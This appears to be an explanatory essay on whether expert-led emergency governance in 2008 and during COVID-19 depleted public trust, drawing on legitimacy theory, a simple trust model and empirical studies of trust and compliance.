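# Public trust and compliance after expert-led crisis management

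## Expert rule in emergencies and the question of its later cost

Technocratic crisis management is the handling of an emergency mainly by unelected experts and agencies, with less legislative debate than usual. The two largest recent cases are the financial crisis of 2008, when central banks and finance ministries lent, guaranteed and spent enormous sums within weeks, and the COVID-19 pandemic, when health agencies and scientific advisers shaped the rules on who could leave home or open a shop. Elected bodies normally take much longer to decide such matters. Both episodes left a dispute over whether the experts, even if they handled the emergency well, reduced the public goodwill that governments would want in later emergencies.

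The nature of a crisis encourages governments to hand decisions to experts. *Governing the Pandemic* (Boin, McConnell and 't Hart, 2021) uses an older definition of a crisis, taken from crisis research, in which those who govern perceive a serious threat to a society's basic values and have to make critical decisions quickly and in great uncertainty. Time pressure rules out most legislative hearings, amendments and bargaining, and uncertainty makes the few people who understand the money markets or the virus more valuable. Governments had already been giving experts more power for decades. Chatham House, a London think tank, traces the spread of independent central banks to the early 1990s and notes that their role grew much wider after 2008. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, counts them as a pillar of "unelected power".

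### 2008: loans, guarantees and bailouts

The crisis built up from the summer of 2007 and became a panic after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. In the United States, much of the response came from the central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), whose governors the president appoints. The law normally limits whom the Fed may lend to, for how long and against what collateral. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the Fed got past those limits by reviving Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, a 1932 provision it had not used to lend to non-bank firms since 1936. With that authority, the Fed opened lending programmes for whole markets, such as the market in companies' short-term debt. It also gave tailored help to four firms it considered too big to fail: the investment bank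 Bear Stearns, the insurer AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America. The section seemed to permit only loans, so when the Fed wanted to buy assets, it set up companies to buy them.

Credit under Section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. *Federal Reserve System* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, covers all the Fed's emergency loan programmes and puts their peak at more than $1 trillion. The auditors also noted that the Fed's regional banks had hired most of their outside contractors without competitive bidding, mainly because of the hurry. Congress had not voted on any of the Section 13(3) loans. Borrowers repaid them in full, with interest, and the Fed earned more than $30 billion.

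Congress did vote on the other half of the rescue. A central bank loan helps a firm that is short of cash but does little for one whose debts exceed its assets, so the Treasury needed new money to help firms of the second kind. Its original proposal was three pages long, according to *TARP Implementation*, a paper on the resulting Troubled Asset Relief Program. The House of Representatives rejected a first version of the bill. Four days later, it passed another by 263 votes to 171, and President George W. Bush signed it immediately, as JURIST's *$700 billion US financial rescue bill becomes law* (2008) reported. The act let the Treasury commit up to $700 billion and gave it broad discretion in doing so. According to the Treasury's *About TARP*, the department eventually paid out $443.5 billion, at a lifetime cost of about $31.1 billion.

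Britain's nominal support for its banks was larger still. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, puts the peak at £1,162 billion, but £1,029 billion of that was in guarantees and other commitments, and only £133 billion was cash. The schemes ran at different times, so the full sum was never available at once.

Much of this looked like technical routine. *Technocratic exceptionalism* (2018), an article on the periods before, during and after the crisis, mainly argues that central bankers set democratic norms aside through mundane practices, while scholars who study emergencies watch for a dramatic suspension of normal politics. If that is right, citizens may have had no clear moment at which to object.

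### 2020: lockdowns and vaccines

In Britain the experts sat on SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which began to meet regularly at the end of January 2020. The government first aimed to slow the spread of the virus. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than earlier estimates. On 16 March a research group at Imperial College London published a model in which hundreds of thousands of people in the UK would die unless policy changed. The same day, the government advised people to keep their distance from one another. A compulsory lockdown followed on 23 March. In December the UK became the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine and start giving it. The independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* records that decision-making often bypassed the Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers. The Inquiry calls for time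 limits on emergency powers and regular reports to parliament on their use.

In Australia, political leaders gave daily press conferences beside their chief medical officers. Monash Lens' *Public health experts* (2020) described this arrangement as having "all the hallmarks of an autocratic technocracy". New Zealand's director-general of health, Ashley Bloomfield, became a household name. In Sweden, the chief epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, went beyond giving advice and decided key parts of the strategy himself.

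Sweden was the exception. Boin and colleagues stress that in most countries politicians made the critical decisions, and that some went further than their experts advised, for instance by closing schools. Politicians still said they were "following the science", because the experts' authority helped to justify painful measures and gave them someone to share the blame. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reprints the UK Inquiry's finding that such language gave the public a misleading impression that SAGE's advice alone determined decisions, and that this may have contributed to threats and abuse against some of the experts.

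"Expert-led" covers two different arrangements. The Fed made decisions itself, while SAGE advised ministers, who made the decisions and justified them by citing SAGE's advice. Under the second arrangement, scientists can lose the public's trust over choices they did not make. The legal scholar Joelle Grogan adds that expertise does not solve the democratic problem, especially when experts and ministers meet in private. Grogan also notes that the decisions in 2020 affected basic freedoms as well as the use of public money.

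Ordinary people had to put up with the bank rescues, but during the pandemic they had to change their daily behavior for months, mostly where no police officer could see them.

### Trust, trustworthiness, legitimacy and compliance

Trust is a person's expectation that an institution will act competently and in the public's interest. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, defines it more loosely in its survey report *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) as a belief that a person or institution will act in line with one's "expectation of positive behaviour". Australia's official review of its pandemic response, the COVID-19 Response Inquiry, is closer to the stricter definition, saying that the public must be able to trust government to decide competently and in people's best interests.

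An institution is trustworthy if it deserves that expectation. In an interview for the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls trustworthiness more important than trust, because trust is only the response. Trustworthiness is also harder to observe. In *The quest for trustworthiness*, O'Neill (2009) asks how patients and citizens without expert knowledge can judge experts, and very few voters in 2008 or 2020 could have checked the Fed's collateral or an epidemic model. The political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) offers some outward signs in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*. In her account, a trustworthy government keeps its promises or has exceptionally good reasons for breaking them, decides and enforces with reasonable fairness, and delivers goods and services. When an institution has failed in these ways, distrust is warranted, and a campaign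 to restore trust without repairing the institution would mislead people.

Legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed, even when one dislikes the decision. Levi argues that trustworthiness may be necessary for legitimacy but is not sufficient, because people also want an acceptable justification for who holds power and how they got it. This matters for expert agencies because even when a central bank is honest, skilled and right about the danger, citizens may still ask who gave it the authority to choose which firms survive.

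Compliance means following a rule or advice, whatever the motive. It is voluntary when people are not acting because punishment is likely. Levi calls the large middle ground "quasi-voluntary" compliance, in which the law requires something and people do it because they have confidence in the government and feel obligated.

A driver's response to a speed limit can illustrate the differences between trust, trustworthiness, legitimacy and compliance. She thinks the transport minister is a fool who does favours for the bus companies, but when he lowers the limit on her street to 20 miles an hour, she drives at 20. She complies without trusting him. She may regard the limit as legitimate because she believes that ministers have the right to set speed limits and that people ought to keep to them, or she may slow down because there is a camera on the corner. If she still drives at 20 after someone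 removes the camera, her compliance is voluntary. Whether the minister is trustworthy depends on what he did, such as whether he looked at the accident figures or took the bus companies' money, not on her opinion of him. Her neighbour admires the minister and agrees with the limit, but drives at 35 because he is late for work.

Obedience is poor evidence that people consider an authority legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber listed habit, fear and calculation among the reasons people obey, and added that some submit because they see no acceptable alternative. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) therefore distinguish the felt obligation to obey from actual compliance in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*. The felt obligation matters in practice. The OECD observes that trusted governments find it easier to win acceptance for their policies without heavy enforcement, and Tyler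 and Mentovich (2023) warn in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* that threats can weaken people's own commitment to the rules.

Eyal and Fu (2025) take a more radical view in *The Work of Legitimacy*. They doubt that belief can sustain a system of rule at all, since the same person may obey out of conviction one day and for a quite different reason the next. They look instead at the people who explain rules to the public, grant exemptions and defend the rules against challenge. On this account, a government could lose legitimacy because its staff left, even if public opinion did not change. The worry is plausible, since the COVID-19 Response Inquiry found that many of the health professionals, experts and officials Australia had relied on were no longer in their posts.

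### The argument in five premises

The same inquiry summarized the general fear when it said that trust had eroded and that the population was unlikely to accept many of the pandemic measures again. The following argument spells out that fear and extends it to artificial intelligence (AI).

1. Authorities draw on a stock of public support. People accept unwelcome decisions partly out of a general goodwill (political scientists call it diffuse support) that does not depend on the latest results. It would count against this if acceptance rose and fell only with approval of the current decision, or with the risk of a penalty.
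2. Expert-led crisis management tends to reduce that stock. It would count against this if support fell just as far where legislatures kept control, or if deaths, lost jobs and scandals accounted for the whole decline.
3. The loss lasts. A return to the earlier level of support within a few years would count against this.
4. The loss lowers later compliance or removes later powers. It would count against this if people who had lost trust went on following rules and advice as before, and legislatures left emergency powers alone.
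5. The AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do much of the work that people do now, will need that compliance and those powers. It would count against this if governments could manage the transition with ordinary law and a handful of companies, and had little to ask of the public.

The conclusion is that expert-run emergency governance of AI could use up support that later stages of the transition require. The argument for this depends on all five premises. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

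The "or" in premise 4 makes the argument somewhat stronger, because evidence against one possibility doesn't rule out the other. Individuals can stop following advice even if the law doesn't change. A legislature can also take powers away while most citizens pay no attention, and Congress did narrow the Fed's authority under Section 13(3) in 2010.

Premise 2 is awkward to test because it makes a comparison. Emergencies hurt people, and those who have been through one may think less of whoever was in charge, expert or not. One would therefore expect trust to fall after 2008 or 2020 even if technocracy had nothing to do with it. Another reason for caution comes from the political scientist Eri Bertsou, who noted in May 2020, in *Public demand for technocratic expertise rises in times of crisis*, that the public in Europe appeared broadly to support the experts' involvement. If people wanted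 experts involved, any later loss of support has to come from something the experts or their governments later did, or from people changing their minds about having wanted them.

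## Legitimacy as a stock of public support

The idea that authorities draw on a stock of support comes from the political scientist David Easton. In *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965), he separated specific support, which is approval of what the present authorities are doing, from diffuse support, which he likened to a reservoir of goodwill that a government can draw on when it makes an unwelcome decision.

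Easton (1975), in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, returned to the question soon after the Watergate scandal, asking whether Americans were moving from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents, a change that could be "traumatic" for a political system. Governments often lose specific support, but on this account the greater danger comes when people begin to blame the office rather than the person holding it.

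Malcolm Fairbrother tested how trust in government affects support for a pollution tax, in an experiment that the political scientists Citrin and Stoker describe in a 2018 review of research on political trust. He told some people that cuts in other taxes would offset the new tax, and others that the government had only promised such cuts. The difference did not matter to people who trusted the government. Among those who did not, support dropped notably when the offset was only a promise. A trusted government can therefore gain support for a policy before it delivers what it promised. This matters in an emergency, when much of what a government offers is a promise, such as that a lockdown will be short or that bailed-out banks will pay the money back.

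### How goodwill turns into compliance

In Margaret Levi's account of quasi-voluntary compliance, whether people comply can also depend on whether they expect others to. Levi expects people who think a government neither trustworthy nor legitimate to comply only under coercion. Those who think it trustworthy will comply if they believe it will make free-riders comply too. Only those who also think it legitimate will comply without coercion or any assurance that others will do the same.

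The stock of public support can be large in one part of a country and very small in another. In the two world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered for the army in high numbers while French-speaking Canadians resisted. Levi traces the resistance partly to distrust of the government, which came from broken promises about bilingual education and a reasonable fear that officers would give orders only in English. French speakers also doubted the government's right to conscript them, because they believed the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada itself was invaded.

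In research on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve problems. Scharpf (2014), in *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap*, matches these to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and "for the people". Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process between input and output. This includes whether decision-makers are efficient, answer for their decisions, let citizens see how they reached them and consult the groups concerned.

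Expert agencies have little input legitimacy by design. Schmidt notes that scholars mostly tie the European Central Bank's legitimacy to the performance of its decisions. This leaves the bank exposed when policy goes wrong. In *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) argues that input and output can offset each other, but that good throughput cannot make up for a lack of either and bad throughput damages both. By this standard, the Fed's emergency loans in 2008 did well on output because they were all repaid. But they had little input legitimacy because Congress did not vote on them, and their throughput was weak because most contractors were hired without competitive bids.

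### Trust as a running tally

The rival view is that there is hardly any reservoir of public support. In this view, people keep a running tally of how well the government has done lately, adjust it for whether their own party is in charge, and report the result to pollsters as trust. Easton answered a version of this argument in his 1975 article, which quotes a manuscript by Jack Citrin and David Elkins: "people are cynical of public officials when they disapprove of what they are doing."

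Four decades of further research gave that view considerable support. Citrin and Stoker conclude that politics is the most promising explanation for changes in trust, and that personality and upbringing mostly set a person's starting level. Trust falls when governments miss their goals or break rules of proper conduct. Across rich countries, confidence in political institutions changes with the unemployment rate. Citrin and Stoker therefore place political trust closer to specific than to diffuse support. In *Republicans trust the government more than Democrats do under their own presidents*, Morisi (2019) found that having a president from their own side also raised trust, by up to 16 percentage points among American conservatives and up to 10 among liberals.

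A public that keeps a running tally of its government's performance has some advantage, because it would soon stop supporting a bad government that a deep reservoir of support could sustain for years.

Neither view holds up well in its pure form. *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation*, which followed the same West Germans from 1974 to 1976, found that satisfaction with performance affected people's attitude to the political system, and found no support for the idea that they acquire this attitude early and keep it whatever happens. Hetherington (1998), however, found that trust in government shaped Americans' feelings about the president more strongly than those feelings shaped trust, which would be odd if trust were only a summary of what people thought of the president.

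### A model that covers both views

The disagreement is largely about how fast people revise their goodwill, and two equations can express it:

- T = D + wP
- D next year = D + a(N + P − D)

T is trust as measured in polls, and D is diffuse support, both on a scale from 0 to 100. P is this year's performance as the citizen sees it, with zero for an ordinary year, and w is the weight the citizen gives that performance when answering a pollster. N is the level of goodwill that ordinary performance sustains in the long run.

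The bracketed term in the second equation, the surprise, is the gap between the goodwill this year's performance would justify and the goodwill people already feel. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of that gap they close in a year. If a is near 0, diffuse support is Easton's reservoir, while if a is 1, it is the running tally, which records only last year's performance. Party enters through P, because citizens judge their own side more kindly. When a different party takes power, measured trust jumps at once, even if diffuse support has not changed.

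The numbers in this example are invented. Let N be 60, let diffuse support start at 60, and let w be 0.5. A serious failure scores −40, so measured trust that year is 60 − 20 = 40. Diffuse support then falls by 4 points if the public adjusts slowly (a = 0.1) and by 20 if it adjusts fast (a = 0.5). Every year after the failure is ordinary.

| Invented example | Trust in the last bad year | One year later | Five years later |
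|---|---|---|---|
| One bad year, slow adjustment | 40.0 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| One bad year, fast adjustment | 40.0 | 40.0 | 58.8 |
| Four bad years, slow adjustment | 29.2 | 46.2 | 51.0 |
| Four bad years, fast adjustment | 5.0 | 22.5 | 57.7 |

A poll taken during a single bad year could not be used to distinguish the two publics, since both report 40. After five ordinary years, the fast public's support has almost fully recovered, even from four bad years in a row. Because the slow public's support changes gradually, one bad year has little effect on it, but five years after a long failure it is still 9 points short of full recovery.

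People may adjust faster to bad news than to good. Citrin and Stoker report that Hetherington and Thomas Rudolph argue that economic downturns lower trust more than recoveries rebuild it, because the public pays more attention to bad news. If a is 0.5 for bad surprises and 0.1 for good ones, a single bad year leaves trust at 46.9 five years later, lower than any five-year figure in the table. The fear that a crisis will use up legitimacy is most justified if people adjust this way. Young adults, whose attitudes are still forming, may also adjust faster than older people.

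### What the American record shows

If trust is a running tally of performance, it should recover when performance does. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025), a Pew Research Center compilation, tracks the share of Americans who trust Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. That share fell from 77% in 1964 to 25% in October 1980 and rose to 44% four years later. It fell again to 22% in 1994 and returned to 44% in 2000. Both recoveries came while the economy was growing. After 2008 the economy recovered but trust did not, which Citrin and Stoker call an anomaly. Trust has stayed at about 30% or less since 2007 and stood at 17% in September 2025. The two earlier recoveries, each about 20 points within six years, suggest that trust adjusts fairly fast, but neither came close to the 1964 level. A running tally can explain this only if perceived performance also never returned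 to its earlier level.

A change of president is a cleaner test because it changes the party in charge overnight but leaves most of the government's record the same. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre that worked with the nonprofit USAFacts, asked 1,036 adults in July and August 2026 how much they trusted information from federal agencies. The share of Republicans with at least moderate trust had risen from 26% before the 2024 presidential election to 49%, while the share of Democrats had fallen from 72% to 41%. Democrats had been 46 points more likely than Republicans to report this trust, and were now 8 points less likely. Experts produce most of this information, yet trust in it still shifted with the president's party.

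Some of that swing may be a response to real changes, because a new president appoints agency heads who can alter what the agencies publish. Pew's polls suggest that much of the swing in general trust came too early for this explanation. Among Democrats, trust in the federal government fell from 35% in May 2024 to 15% in February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and to 9% by September. Trust among independents, who had no winning or losing side, hardly changed. It was 20% in the Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025), against 19% a year earlier.

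Performance still matters somewhat within the governing party. The Partnership for Public Service (2026) found that Republicans' ratings of how the government operates had worsened by April 2026, when 54% said it was operating better than before and 28% said worse.

These swings mean that ordinary trust polls are a poor measure of the reservoir of public support. Trust that drops 31 points among Democrats in two years can't be mostly diffuse support in Easton's sense. This matters for any claim about the pandemic, because the United States changed presidents in the middle of it. Between August 2020 and April 2021, trust in Washington fell from 28% to 9% among Republicans and rose from 12% to 36% among Democrats. Someone who looked at only one party would conclude that the pandemic had destroyed trust or tripled it, depending on the party.

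A better but still rough gauge is trust among people whose party is out of power, since they have no partisan reason to view the government favorably. In 1964, under a Democratic president, 73% of Republicans trusted the federal government. In 1972, under Richard Nixon, 48% of Democrats did. The figure for Democrats was 20% in early 2006, under George W. Bush, and 9% in September 2025. Trust among the president's own party has also fallen, from 80% in 1964 to 26% in 2025. Changes in which party holds the presidency cannot explain a decline in both groups. It looks more like a sixty-year loss of underlying public support, most of which came before the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

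### Obedience to disliked decisions

Approval polls cannot test Easton's claim, because it is about what people do when they disapprove. If people keep obeying decisions they dislike, even when they face no penalty for disobeying, something other than recent results must explain their obedience. The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira made the question of why people obey such decisions central to their research on courts. Courts are well suited to studying this because they disappoint one side in every case and have no army to enforce their rulings.

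The US Supreme Court generally enjoys more public confidence than Congress or the executive, and Citrin and Stoker show that the partisan gap in confidence has been smaller for the Court than for the executive. Both facts fit the idea of a reservoir of support. But partisans' support for the Court also changes after major rulings and appointments, depending on whether they like the ideological direction, and scholars still dispute how large and lasting these changes are.

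Levi gives an example from outside government, a study with John Ahlquist of dockworkers' unions in the United States and Australia. Members refused to load certain cargoes in protest at Japan's invasion of Manchuria and, later, at apartheid in South Africa. They lost pay and risked their jobs, and some risked jail, for the sake of strangers. Not everyone agreed with these decisions, but virtually everyone went along. Levi credits open debate, direct votes on officers and contracts, and leaders who had to answer to the members. The unions earned one kind of support by delivering good wages, but they also needed input legitimacy to ask members to make sacrifices for others.

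### Whether use can refill the reservoir

The dockworkers' case also suggests that drawing on support need not reduce it. Levi, Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler describe a "virtuous circle" in which competent and fair government makes people feel obliged to comply, and their compliance gives the government more capacity to deliver and earn further support. Their evidence comes from African surveys about willingness to pay tax, and they had no measure of whether people paid. Levi also names wars, depressions and natural disasters as times when a population comes together and works out which values it shares. A crisis can therefore add to the stock of support, apart from the short-lived rise that often occurs at its start.

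Likewise, nothing in the equations lowers diffuse support merely because a government has used its authority. Support falls when performance disappoints and rises when the government does better than people had come to expect, which is easier when they expect little. Levi cites research in which badly served rural people often trusted their government more than people who had received fairly decent services, apparently because they expected less. Similarly, if an agency handles one emergency brilliantly, people may see an average performance in the next one as a failure.

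The equations would need another term to represent expert rule itself reducing the stock of public support. This term would capture the support lost because people had no say, even when the policy works. Scharpf's and Schmidt's categories make such a loss plausible, and it may be larger when the policy fails, because an agency with little input legitimacy then has no other source of support.

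## Measuring trust and its effect on compliance

The fear that a crisis reduces public support matters mostly if people who trust a government less also comply with it less. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 67 studies, totalling nearly 1.5 million observations. The average correlation with political trust was 0.11 for compliance with health measures and 0.10 for vaccination, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a population trusts the government and half complies, a correlation of 0.11 means that 55.5% of the trusting half comply, compared with 44.5% of the other half.

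For compliance, Devine and colleagues found this modest link only in Europe and North America. *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis*, a systematic review of 151 studies from 62 countries, concludes that a positive relationship is "not self-evident".

### What trust questions ask

The European Social Survey asks people to rate their trust in their country's politicians from 0 to 10. Most Scandinavians answer above 5, so the same score can be low in one country and high in another. *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19* (Bargain and Aminjonov, 2020) therefore measures trust in each region as the share of people who scored above their country's average.

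Some questions come closer to measuring diffuse support than others. Lalot, Abrams and colleagues (2023), in *Compliance in crisis*, asked how often British governments "of any party" put the nation's needs above their party's interests. Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt (2021), in *Predictors of self-reported adherence to COVID-19 guidelines*, measured confidence in the government's ability to handle the pandemic, which is specific support. Answers to questions about specific support may be more strongly linked to behavior, since both concern the same policy. *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour*, a survey of 23,733 people in 23 countries, reports a typical association of 0.173 with handwashing, avoiding crowds and self-quarantine.

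Question wording can also bias the answers. Lalot and colleagues asked some people whether they agreed that politicians are mainly in politics for their own benefit. People who tend to agree with any survey statement will appear distrustful on that question.

The results depend even more on which institution the question names. In Devine and colleagues' analysis, trust in government had a correlation of 0.12 with compliance and 0.07 with vaccination. Trust in public health authorities had a correlation of 0.06 with compliance, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.18 with vaccination. *The association between populist-aligned views and engagement with public health interventions* (Conway-Moore, Birch and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 longitudinal studies, which survey people more than once. One of them, a British study of 633 adults led by Paul, found a similar split. People with low confidence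 in the health service had 7.5 times the odds of later refusing a COVID-19 vaccine, though the plausible range runs from 2 to 27. Low confidence in the central government made no detectable difference. Losing trust may therefore make it harder for a health agency to vaccinate people and for a government to keep them at home.

### What counts as compliance

Most studies measure compliance by asking people what they did. Wright and colleagues used a single question, "Are you following the recommendations from authorities to prevent spread of Covid-19?", with answers from 1 to 7. People forget small lapses and may not know the current rules. Random errors of this kind make a real link between trust and compliance look weaker. But people who want to look responsible may overstate both their trust and their compliance, which would make the link look stronger.

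Phone data avoid these problems but have others. Google's mobility reports compare visits to shops, workplaces and stations with the level of early January to early February 2020. They cover only people whose phones record their location history. They also don't distinguish people who stay away from work to comply with an order from people who have no work to go to, such as a waiter whose restaurant has closed. The data also don't show whether people have friends over or wear masks.

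Vaccination records come closest to an objective measure of compliance, but coverage depends on supply as well as willingness. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) left poorer countries out of its vaccination analysis because many could not get enough doses. *Trust in institutions affects vaccination campaign outcomes* (Leblang, Smith and Wesselbaum, 2024) included them in a comparison of 114 countries and found that higher trust was associated with higher and faster uptake, with a strong association in low- and middle-income countries. Records also don't show why people got vaccinated, so they don't distinguish a nurse who would have lost her job without the vaccine from someone who chose it freely.

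Intentions are a poor substitute for measures of actual compliance. In a nine-country study led by Galasso, included in Conway-Moore and colleagues' review, trust in scientists had an association of 0.127 with the intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Seven months later, its association with having been vaccinated was 0.033, about a quarter as large.

### Why a correlation can mislead

Trusting people may comply more for reasons that have nothing to do with trust. Someone raised to believe that good citizens follow rules may also trust the people who make them, and may keep following the rules even if that trust collapses. Age, income and education can also affect both trust and compliance. In a US study led by Latkin, people who trusted information from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had four times the odds of later getting vaccinated. After adjustment for race, age, gender,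 income and education, the odds ratio fell to 1.8 and was no longer statistically significant.

Compliance can also affect attitudes to the government. A person who has stayed home for six weeks has a motive to believe that the people who asked for it knew what they were doing. A Polish panel led by Oleksy, which surveyed people four times in 2020, found a pattern consistent with this. When people took more precautions than usual, they later feared authoritarianism less. Greater fear of authoritarianism than usual also predicted fewer precautions later. The panel found no link in either direction between precautions and belief in government conspiracies.

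Partisanship can reverse the correlation. Devine and colleagues found that Americans who trusted President Trump complied less and were less willing to be vaccinated, while trust in other American institutions was generally associated with more of both. Trust makes people more likely to take a leader's advice, so its effect depends on what the leader advises. A voter may also take her opinions of both the president and masks from her party, in which case neither opinion causes the other. This partisan sorting may be one reason the average correlation between trust and compliance was higher in North America (0.34) than in Europe (0.15).

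### Following the same people

A panel study can remove the influence of anything about a person that stays constant, such as upbringing or a general respect for rules. Wright and colleagues followed 51,600 British adults from April to June 2020, with an average of 7.3 weekly surveys each. They asked whether someone who was more confident in the government than she usually was would report more compliance than usual in the next survey. In simplified form, their model was:

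- C next week = 0.34 × C this week + b × G this week + other influences

C is reported compliance and G is confidence in the government, each measured as a departure from the person's own average. The 0.34 means that about a third of any change in compliance carries over to the following week. The number b is the effect of confidence on compliance.

The effect was real but tiny. Conway-Moore and colleagues give two figures for this study, 0.021 and 0.235. Their labels seem to be swapped, but Wright and colleagues' description suggests that 0.235 is the correlation across people between confidence and compliance, and 0.021 is b. So nearly all of the apparent link came from comparing different people. If someone's confidence rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) and stayed there, the carry-over would eventually raise the effect from 0.021 to 0.021/(1 − 0.34), or about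 0.03 standard deviations of compliance.

Among the non-time-use factors the researchers tested, only confidence in government predicted later compliance. Confidence in the health service, loneliness, anxiety and knowledge about the virus did not. Compliance did not predict later confidence in government, which counts against reverse causation.

The design assumes that nothing else changed from week to week that affected both confidence and compliance. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that case numbers or fear of the virus might have done so. Their sample was self-selected, with three-quarters women and more than two-thirds degree holders, although they weighted the answers to match the population. People who complied less answered fewer surveys. The compliance question was crude, so the true effect could be larger than 0.03, but it would have to be several times larger to match the association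 found by comparing different people.

### Comparing regions before and after lockdown

Bargain and Aminjonov measured compliance through people's movements rather than their own reports. Their May 2020 discussion paper combines Google data for 233 regions in 19 European countries with trust surveys from 2016, so the answers could not reflect how governments handled COVID-19. They compared how far movement fell after mid-March in more and less trusting regions. If visits to shops and restaurants fell by 60 points in a trusting region and 59 in a distrustful one, and visits had followed the same trend in both regions before, they would attribute the extra point to trust.

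The actual difference was about that size. In the study's estimates, a region one standard deviation higher in trust cut its movement by a further 1.8% to 2.6%. On the index, where 100 points is the normal level of visits, the coefficients imply an extra fall of 0.7 to 1.0 points. A 10-point increase in the strictness of national rules, on a scale of 0 to 100, went with a fall of about 5 points. The rules therefore mattered far more than ordinary differences in trust between regions.

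Trust made the most difference where rules were strictest. It affected work, travel and leisure, but had no visible effect on trips to grocery shops and pharmacies, which most lockdowns allowed. This is the pattern to expect if trust affected obedience, because a general preference for staying home should have reduced those trips too.

The method assumes that mobility in high-trust and low-trust regions would have continued to change similarly without a lockdown. It changed similarly in late February and early March, but the lockdown could have exposed other differences between the regions. For instance, if high-trust regions had more office jobs, more of their residents could have worked from home. Bargain and Aminjonov controlled for unemployment and population density, but not for the share of jobs that could be done remotely.

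### Comparing countries

The largest claims for the effect of trust come from comparisons of whole countries. Bollyky and colleagues estimated infection rates in 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted them for season, altitude, income, population density and likely earlier exposure to similar viruses. Lower rates were associated with higher trust in government and higher trust in other people, but not with scores on indexes of pandemic preparedness.

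If every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and if the association was causal, there would have been an estimated 12.9% fewer infections worldwide. For trust in other people, the estimate was 40.3%. Because the larger figure concerns trust in other people rather than the state, it gives little support to the idea that experts who lose public trust cause epidemics to spread.

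Even the 12.9% is hard to interpret. Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, so the result for trust in government may partly reflect low corruption or trust in other people. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some respondents had already seen how their government handled the virus. The infection figures are model estimates. Bollyky and colleagues call the study exploratory and say it was not designed to identify causes.

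The study also does not clearly connect trust to behavior. People in trusting countries were more likely to be vaccinated, but the study links reduced movement only to low corruption, not to either kind of trust. Vaccination cannot fully explain why trusting countries had fewer infections, because they already had fewer in the first ten months, before vaccines were available.

### Events and experiments

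When a sudden event changes trust during a survey, researchers can compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. They have done this with lockdown announcements and with the scandal over Dominic Cummings, a British government adviser. The comparison assumes that interview dates are as good as random and that nothing else important happened at the same time.

Such natural experiments are better at showing what affects trust than at measuring how trust affects compliance. Measuring that effect requires an event that influences behavior only through trust, and few events do. A lockdown announcement also changes the law, and an official who breaks the rules also shows everyone else that it is possible to break them.

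An experiment can change trust directly. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* combines experiments on 3,761 participants. The experiments raised trust in science by a substantial 0.60 standard deviations but did not measurably change participants' intentions to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks or get vaccinated. The estimated effect on distancing was −0.007 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.07.

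This is the best evidence that the usual correlation overstates the effect of trust, but it is weaker than it looks. Dividing the top of that range by 0.60 gives an effect of 0.12 per standard deviation of trust, so the data are just compatible with an effect of 0.11, the average correlation in Devine and colleagues' analysis. Comparing the experiments with that correlation also requires assuming that trust raised for a few minutes works like trust built up over years. The experiments concerned trust in scientists rather than governments, and measured intentions rather than actions.

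### When trust makes people less careful

Trust might also reduce precautions, because people who are sure that the authorities have an epidemic under control may see less reason to protect themselves. Wright and colleagues, citing Wong and Jensen's work on Singapore, call confidence a possible "double-edged sword" if citizens feel that success is assured whatever they do. Trust can also affect governments. Devine and colleagues cite research by Toshkov and others which found that governments in trusting countries were slower to impose hard restrictions, and that this led to more deaths.

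If trust generally made people complacent, trusting people should see less danger. Devine and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.04 between trust and perceived risk, indistinguishable from zero, although individual studies found correlations in both directions. Bargain and Aminjonov looked for places where trust went with more movement and concluded that there were none, even under mild rules. One version of their model shows a small effect of this kind under mild rules, but it disappears when countries are weighted equally. Trust may well lead to complacency in particular places, as in the Singapore case, without usually doing so.

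Lalot and colleagues studied a different kind of complacency, in people who are neither worried nor trusting. They surveyed 1,523 British adults in May 2020, during the first lockdown. Among people who were very concerned about the pandemic's consequences, trust made no difference to reported compliance. Among the less concerned, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher reported 0.14 standard deviations more compliance. Either concern or trust therefore seemed to be enough for people to comply. A separate survey of 2,413 people that July found the same pattern in general attitudes to obeying the law.

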